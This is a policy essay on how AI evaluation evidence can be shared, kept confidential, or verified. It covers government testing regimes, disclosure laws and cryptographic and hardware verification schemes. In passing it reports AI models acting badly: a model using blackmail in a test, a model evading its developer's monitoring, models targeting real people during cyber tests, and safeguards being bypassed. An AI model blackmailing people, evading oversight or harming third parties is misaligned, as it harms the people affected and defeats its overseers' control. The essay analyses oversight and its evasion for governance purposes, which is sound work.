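Jake Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wants the centre to publish a set of tests alongside the government's classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. He does not think the risk from attackers justifies keeping tests secret. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) compares AI testing with cryptography, where people trust the methods that protect federal computer systems partly because those methods are public.

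The comparison with encryption works better for methods than for test tasks. An enemy who knows exactly how the encryption works still cannot read a message without the secret key. A test task has no such key, and it loses much of its value once its solution is public.

Public reaction to disclosures may also discourage companies from making them. In May 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in a test, Fortune (2025) suggested that the reaction could make other companies less forthcoming. Google had already published safety information on one model weeks after releasing it, and OpenAI had released a model without a system card. A legal duty to publish would make it harder for companies to withhold known problems, but they could still neglect to look for problems or discourage staff from writing them down, which Redwood Research recognises as a danger of its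 own proposal.

### Publishing part of the evidence, or publishing it later

Evaluators can publish their methods and keep the tasks private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends documenting the measures, datasets and procedures, specifying the exact version of the system tested, and reporting uncertainty. Evaluators would withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test. Readers would learn a good deal about how hard the evaluator had tried, but less about how difficult the tasks were. Evaluators could publish a few retired tasks to help readers judge the difficulty.

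Delayed publication works for information that becomes less sensitive over time. Security researchers commonly wait until a software maker has fixed a weakness before they describe it publicly, and evaluators could do the same with faults in a company's monitoring. For commercial secrets, the company and the evaluator could agree on a publication date before the assessment begins, so that the company can't keep postponing it. Evidence published a year late is not much help to anyone deciding whether to release a model, but readers could use it to see which evaluators had judged the evidence well and take that into account the next time.

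Where evidence has to stay private, readers can at least learn what is missing and why. METR can already say whether its conclusions depend on redacted material. Redwood proposes that each company also publish its redaction policy in advance. Outside groups would then read the unredacted report and comment on whether the company had followed its policy. They would also comment on whether the redactions had removed important evidence of risk, because a bad policy could allow that.

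In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2025) examined bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York that required developers to publish safety plans but let them remove trade secrets. Almost anything can count as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and benefits from doing so, including the knowledge that an experiment failed. Hattingh proposed that companies be barred from withholding a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk. Developers would send their redactions and reasons to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend the redaction or suggest another way to disclose the information.

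Hattingh thinks legislators should add such a limit early, because a promise of secrecy can be hard to withdraw. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not simply publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. The Court did allow it to publish data that Monsanto submitted after the law stopped promising secrecy. AI companies could make a similar argument if the first laws to regulate them protect every trade secret without exception.

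### Would independent readers agree?

The dispute between Cotra and the supporters of confidential inspection depends partly on how often independent evaluators would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Researchers could test this by having several groups read the full evidence and write down their conclusions before talking to one another. If the groups nearly always agreed, the public could reasonably rely on a single confidential evaluator. But if they often disagreed, a company could get a favourable verdict by choosing the right evaluator, even if every evaluator was honest.

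Redwood's proposal includes a way to find such groups. Any organisation could apply to read the mostly unredacted report, and a public procedure would select groups with a wide range of views. Applicants might show they were serious by paying a large deposit or collecting signatures. They would have to protect the information, and their members might sign contracts not to take money from AI companies for five years. The range of views matters because AI safety is still a very small community, as Karpf points out, and evaluators who trained together and read the same papers might all make the same mistake.

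There is little evidence so far on how far independent readers would differ. METR and Anthropic differed over whether July's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but Anthropic was judging its own models. Even inside METR, the main November estimate was the view of most of the staff who worked on it, according to Brinsa. Independent groups may well agree about what happened in an incident but disagree about how fast AI is improving. If so, the evidence on rates of progress would be the most valuable to publish, and it is also what Anthropic has been least willing to release.

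## The case for testing and reporting to governments in confidence

Governments already have secrecy rules and legal powers that private evaluators such as METR and Apollo lack. Officials with security clearances can read classified material, and they can go to prison for leaking it. A government can also ask every company the same questions, demand answers if the law allows, and stop a release if the answers are alarming.

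Access to classified information matters most in tests of cyber and weapons capabilities. To judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, a tester needs to know how well the grid is defended and what likely attackers can already do without AI. Intelligence agencies know a great deal about both that they would not share with a nonprofit. A government can also act quietly on a worrying result, for example by warning hospitals and power companies to fix a weakness before attackers learn that a model can find it.

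An agency that tests every company's models can compare them. Private evaluators find this harder because they promise each company confidentiality. If one developer's safeguards were much weaker than its rivals', the agency could tell that developer without revealing how the rivals' safeguards worked.

Most of these advantages depend on legal powers, and the European Union has gone furthest in granting them. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and, as a last resort, order a model off the market. The Commission must protect any trade secrets it learns. In the United States, developers let the federal government test their models voluntarily, although the government has found other ways to pressure them.

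### How the United States tests models

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), early federal testing agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. In May 2026, NIST's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the two earlier ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI could test models before and after release and conduct related research. CAISI was still publishing some of its work, including an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

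By then the White House was worried about AI's skill at hacking. Anthropic had announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which planned a new system of testing:

1. Security and other agencies develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
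2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets this threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The terms must deal with confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders who might leak or steal, and intellectual property.
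4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. They get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies.

Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence for new models. Its benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so they would provide little evidence of whether a model tries to evade its developer's monitoring, as OpenAI's did in July.

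Soon after the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried it out, though CAISI was to continue testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. An Associated Press story in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), found that it had still not resumed publishing. The centre, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence", had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

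Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing by the 1 August deadline and went through it with leading companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Some of those details have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and the government would hold them in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

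The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. If officials showed companies this version on 4 August, the claim of privilege is hard to defend. The government had still not published the framework by early November.

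This is more secrecy than the tests require. There is good reason to keep the benchmark tasks private, and attackers might use a list of trusted partners to choose targets. But they would gain very little from knowing how a company applies, what protection its secrets receive or which law gives the government its authority. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified.

### How Britain's institute tests models

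Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's role as more institutionalised than that of the American testers. Its researchers give models tasks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, look for ways around the models' safeguards, and study whether the models could escape human control. They share their findings with the developer, which can fix problems before release. The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot block a release, and it does not certify models as safe.

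The institute publishes selected results and withholds details that are commercially sensitive or could endanger national security. It also releases its testing software, Inspect, for free, so outsiders can examine part of its method without seeing the sensitive tasks. In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. The public can learn a good deal from such a report about how fast capabilities are growing, but less about whether to trust a particular model.

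The institute has also published embarrassing findings, disclosing in August 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had targeted real people and organisations during its own cyber tests. A government body can evidently keep secrets and still tell the public about failures, including those in its own tests. CAISI's silence therefore looks more like a political choice than an unavoidable result of handling sensitive material.

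### Reports with a public and a confidential version

California requires AI developers to tell the state some things that they do not have to tell the public, though it does not test models itself. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each developer must also follow its framework and publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model.

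SB 53 lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the kind of material removed and justify the removal, as far as possible without revealing it, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules are tighter than the terms METR accepted in November, but SB 53 does not provide for an independent reader who, like METR, could say whether the missing material mattered.

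California requires frontier AI developers to report in confidence to its Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

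The definition of an incident leaves a large gap. A developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, when a warning would be much less useful. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face qualified. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the experts who advised California had warned that it would be difficult to define adverse events and to find enough officials to monitor the reports.

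New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also separate what the public reads from what officials read. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The European code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

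| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | In use; the Commission gained power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
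| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries if needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. European officials therefore see much more than California's do, although the European public may see less than Californians do.

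The national security exception could matter for American models, because a developer might be unable to show European officials its results on a classified American benchmark. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders can't tell whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose access too.

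### Does anyone check the reports?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that California holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to verify that they keep them. ARI expects the state to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that policymakers who act before they understand AI may entrench rules that don't work, but that serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Under the law, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. The approach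 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

ARI is right about the current law. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write, and SB 53 gives it no right to test a model or inspect a company. The attorney general can sue over a false statement but first has to find out that it is false. Singer and colleagues largely accept this, since they want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They present SB 53 as a first step, which is fair, because a confidential report gives a later inspector a specific claim to check, and a company that has lied to a state in writing is in a worse position than one that has said nothing. Illinois requires an annual outside audit, which provides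 some of the checking that California lacks.

Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. This is a reason to read its judgement of the law with some care, though it also describes weaknesses that reflect poorly on California.

### Thresholds that companies cannot see

A company cannot easily plan for a threshold it is not allowed to know. It may finish a model, promise it to customers and then learn that the government considers the model dangerous. It also cannot argue that the threshold is too low, or that officials have applied it more strictly to one developer than to another. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* points out that even inside a participating company, most of the people building the model may not know the rules, because few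 have clearances.

The problem is worse for companies that were not at the August briefing. Semafor reported beforehand that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to a process they had not read about. Smaller developers and those that publish their weights told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit their models, and they worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". However, a developer outside the framework can release a model without waiting 30 days. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the document.

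Without a published standard, outsiders also find it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The decision had apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around the models' safeguards, and officials had relied on no formal test or agreed threshold. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so people could not tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing the company. If anything, the episode supports agreeing on a threshold and publishing it, but it isn't evidence that the framework works badly, because the framework did not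 yet exist.

Defenders of classified testing can reply that a developer may ask the government about a model still in development, and that officials can share their assessments with developers. This helps companies that are already talking to the government. For other companies, officials could describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the test tasks secret. Those companies could then run their own tests and get a fair idea of how close their models were to the threshold.

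Someone outside the NSA could also check its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outside assessment would catch technical mistakes without exposing the tests, but it would be less effective against political pressure because the centres depend on government funding. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) offers a better remedy for political pressure by proposing that developers be able to challenge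 restrictions in court and that the government be required to disclose its reasons.

### Access that depends on goodwill

The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary testing could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part. A company with something to hide has the most reason to decline, and it can do so just when its model becomes dangerous. Even a willing company may get little scrutiny if the criteria are narrow or 30 days is too short. The leaked terms exclude models with published weights, including those from Chinese developers that have worried Washington. Testing before release would be most valuable for these models, because their developers cannot recall them after a bad result.

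In practice an American company may find it hard to refuse. OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone in June, but began with a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after the action against Anthropic. It got approval for a broad launch in July. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao (2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*) that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Levi and colleagues add that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts. Such pressure can get companies that fear the government to cooperate, but it doesn't assure the public that officials will test every dangerous model or apply the same rules to each.

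A law could provide that assurance. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the order created the most important part of a workable mandatory system, a government benchmark that can detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, but undermined it by leaving participation optional. Another Just Security article explains that the president could not lawfully have required licences without authority from an existing or new statute. According to Gao, Anthropic has asked for mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous releases. Singer and colleagues suggest that Congress use California's experience as evidence when it designs federal rules.

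A law would also have to bind the government. CAISI stopped publishing because officials told it to, and its agreements with companies gave the public no right to its findings. A duty to publish at least a summary of each test would make it harder for officials to stop publication again.

### Governments that want what they test

Officials who test whether a model can attack computers may decide they want to use it for that. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work. If its testers learn that a model has found an unknown weakness in common software, the agency can have the software fixed or keep the weakness secret for its own use.

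Signs of this conflict have already appeared. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House cited national security and doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Three days after signing the order on testing, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. None of this proves that officials have misused a test, but secrecy would make such misuse hard to discover.

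A government that relies on a model has a reason to test it honestly, because a model that ignores instructions is dangerous to its user. The same memorandum tells agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. But a user mainly wants to know whether the model will follow instructions, while the public also needs to know what harm people could do with it. The order's clearinghouse, which coordinates software repairs, would help if agencies had to send it every weakness they found in testing.

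Separating the tester from the user would be a stronger safeguard. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of real attacks, which it could get by borrowing cleared staff or asking the NSA to help write the tests. It would also need to be as secure as the intelligence agencies it replaced. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems containing details of models and cyber threats could become a target.

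## The case for technical proof in place of trust

A government that tests models in secret may convince itself that they are safe, but it cannot convince its rivals. China has no reason to believe the NSA's verdict on an American model, and the United States is very unlikely to accept a Chinese ministry's verdict on a Chinese one. METR would not be much help either, since it is an American organisation that works inside American companies.

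A country may refuse to hold back its own AI industry unless it knows others are holding back too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a country acting alone could fall behind and still face the accidents and attacks that other countries' models make possible. Amodei made a similar argument about companies, and it is stronger for states because no higher authority can make them keep a promise.

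People also make poor inspectors of computers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, someone without special tools can learn essentially nothing about what a computer is calculating by being in the same room. A hall of chips that is training a forbidden model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. But an inspector who can see the data and code could steal them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and considers it the central political challenge for some agreements. An inspector can also take a bribe or make a mistake, and the other government may never find out. If the evidence is a calculation, each government can repeat it on its own machines.

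States already admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, so rivals do not insist on technical proof alone. But those inspectors rely heavily on instruments, and an agreement on AI would need some equivalent. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

### Fingerprints and spot checks

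A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer that publishes the hash of a model therefore commits itself to that exact model without revealing it. If the developer later shows an inspector a different model, that model's hash will not match the published one.

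The same method works for a record of what a data centre has been doing. *Recomputation* means running part of the work again to see whether the record is true:

1. The developer divides its work into segments and records what went into each one and what came out. It keeps the records and gives the checker only their hashes.
2. The checker picks some segments at random. The developer has already handed over the hashes, so it can't change the records to suit the choice.
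3. The developer takes the chosen records into a secured room. Computers there compare them with the hashes, run the work again and see whether they get the same results.
4. Only the answer leaves the room, in a form that both sides agreed beforehand.

Suppose 1% of the segments are false. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a true segment, so 300 checks miss all the false ones with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. This hardly depends on the total number of segments, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million segments as for a hundred thousand. False segments are harder to catch when they are rarer. If one segment in a thousand is false, 300 checks miss them all 74% of the time, and the checker needs about 3,000 to get back to 5%.

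A cheat has to escape detection in every round of checks. With 300 new checks each month, a developer that falsifies 1% of its work has about one chance in 8,500 of going undetected for three months. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design from June 2026, relies on this cumulative risk. A state that wants to stay in an agreement while breaking it must never get caught, so the checks only have to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

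The calculation assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. But AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a computation, so the checker has to allow a margin of error, and a cheat could try to stay within it. Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. An honest developer can fail a check too, because of a faulty chip or a software bug. If every mismatch counts as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if both sides get used to excusing mismatches, a cheat can blame a malfunction. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

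Spot checks cover only the work that the developer has declared. To show that it has declared everything, the developer can account for its chips' time. For example, 10,000 chips have 240,000 chip-hours a day. If verified work used 235,000 of those, at most 5,000 remain for anything else, and the checker can judge whether that is enough to matter. The developer could cheat by claiming that a job took longer than it did, so the checker also needs a good estimate of how fast the chips can work.

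### Equipment for rivals

A developer could falsify its records before hashing them, so the checker wants an independent copy of the evidence. The June design gets this copy from a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. The tap is an optical splitter with no software in it, which divides the light in the data centre's cables. A simple device hashes the copy, and only the hashes go to the other government. Both sides can take a splitter apart to confirm that it contains nothing else. The target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months.

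The secured room is harder, because its computers must handle the developer's secrets and each government would suspect a chip that the other had supplied. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical make-up of its silicon, and the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have had little success with the same problem. The design therefore has each government bring computers it trusts. One-way links control what can enter or leave, and the machines check each other's results, so a cheat would have to fool a machine built by its adversary.

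In confidential computing, the AI chip encrypts data so that the machine's owner cannot read it, and signs a statement of which code it is running. Anthropic has worked with Pattern Labs, a security firm, on using this technology to protect customers' data and model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how it could also support model evaluations. The developer and the evaluator would approve the code together, and the test would run without either seeing the other's secrets. Matching hashes of the tested and released models would show that they were the same.

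Some of Nvidia's recent chips already offer confidential computing, and the Oxford Martin initiative considers it usable at a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, which is a serious gap if the party suspected of cheating owns the data center. Users also have to trust Nvidia. METR might reasonably do so when it tests an American company's model, but China's government would not.

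A tamper-resistant enclosure counters physical attacks by destroying the chip inside if someone tries to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that contains a secure processor as well as the AI chip. The processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. In November 2024 they thought developers could design and test such a device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

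Scher and Thiergart also favor a much cruder method, restricting the cables that connect chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions in text send out very little. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still serve customers, but its outside connection would be too slow for a large training run spread over many groups. This method needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never see any code. However, it would hinder permitted training as much as forbidden training, so it suits a complete pause better than a slowdown.

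### Proving which model gave an answer

With a good enough zero-knowledge proof, the two sides would not need a secured room, because no one else's computer would have to handle the developer's data. The difficulty has been speed. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best such proofs for language models were thousands of times slower than running the model.

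Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, introduced a much faster system called FlashProve. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) explains that the developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer can then prove that the model with this fingerprint produced a particular reply, without revealing anything about the weights. Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model that Meta has made public.

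*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the time, storage and computing power the proofs require. Preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving a reply uses about 72 times as much chip time as generating it, or about 94 times as much compared with a heavily loaded system.

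No company would pay that for every reply, but spot checks would be affordable. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, proofs of 300 random replies would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. At the published speed, a single H100 could produce those proofs in under an hour. Customers already have the replies, so the developer could not change them after learning which ones the checker picked. Evaluators could use the same method to confirm that the company is serving the model they tested, which Pogorelec points out they cannot do now.

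FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is its main practical limit. An AI agent working on a long software task uses far more, and evaluators most need to know which model they are dealing with in such tasks. Pogorelec also reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the formal version of the protocol and the program all match. They used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, but someone still has to check by hand whether the formal statements mean what the paper claims. The code is public, so a suspicious government can do this itself instead of trusting Anthropic.

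*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that requires less computation but gives weaker assurance. The developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only random parts of it. This suits a customer who suspects a provider of cutting corners, but is less suitable for a government that wants to keep even those parts secret.

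Proving how a developer trained a model is harder than proving a single reply. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that rules based on the amount of computing used in training still depend on developers' own reports. They believe about 36 months of work could produce a proof of concept that adds less than 10% to the cost of training. Earlier systems only handle models with up to about 13 billion weights. Their forecast seems optimistic, because FlashProve still multiplies the cost by 72 just to prove a single reply.

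### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues would combine several methods, because none of them is reliable enough alone. In their scheme a checker has to establish that:

- the declared models and outputs came from the declared work;
- the models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
- known data centres did nothing else;
- no hidden data centres exist.

A cheater will target whichever of these four points is easiest to evade. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

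| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their activity for confidential analysis | A supplier may have sabotaged the chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much the chips are working, and recomputation tests the explanation | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
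| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Those who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it only 1 time in 64. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, which probably overstates their independence. A government that controls the building can attack the chips, taps and sensors together. It can also weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme by frightening its engineers.

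Three of the six layers depend on people, so even this scheme requires some trust. Baker and colleagues think these three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The scheme also covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Someone could still run a stolen or forbidden model on fewer chips, which Baker and colleagues admit might also be dangerous.

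Harack and colleagues studied which agreements states could verify under deliberately difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms would make each chip more useful, and that an agreement might have to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. They still concluded that states could verify many kinds of agreement. For instance, a project in which countries pool their resources is verifiable today because its members can see its work.

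A slowdown would need rules about what happens inside data centres, and compliance with such rules cannot be verified today. Harack and colleagues think it could be after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. One of their plans combines special-purpose devices in each data centre with a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. They are much less hopeful about AI weapons, because these move around and armies will not want to open them to inspection. The two reports broadly agree, but Miles Brundage helped write both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

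### What researchers have built since

David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), surveyed work on verifying what data centres are doing. He says he is not an expert and used AI agents for much of the research. He found that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. If countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm it, since a shutdown is fairly easy to check and any milder restriction is not. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

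*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging experiments. Kimpson put a sensor around the power supply of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He then built a detection program using only the recordings of idling and inference. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of training, even when he disguised them in five different ways. In one test he hid training by alternating it with permitted work, and the program caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

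Scher and Thiergart had expected it to be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a capable state was cheating, so this result is better than they might have hoped. But a state would have time to invent a sixth disguise. The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That would be tolerable for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 an hour, unless the program could compare readings from many chips before raising an alarm.

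The most worrying result is that the program may learn to treat training as normal, and miss it later, if the operator secretly runs training while recording the sample of permitted work from which the program learns. This may happen without raising suspicious alarms during permitted work. Someone would have to check the original recording by other means, such as recomputation, which would again require a secured room.

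Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests a simpler first step, in which companies would regularly report how much compute they devote to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would verify the figures. Lifland considers this necessary for nearly any slowdown short of switching the chips off. For example, a company that has promised to delay using a new model internally could break that promise by running the model on chips that no auditor can see. The public would at first have to trust the auditors, but taps and sensors could later do some of their work. Such reports would also help with a problem METR faced in November, when much of the best evidence about Anthropic's progress concerned compute.

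Researchers disagree about what to build first. Some would begin by verifying that chips are only running approved models, which would support a complete pause in training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most of the effort into this. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui's caution seems right, because governments that can verify only a complete pause may choose to have no agreement.

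The number of people working on these problems is growing from a low base. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

### Hidden data centres and unsafe models

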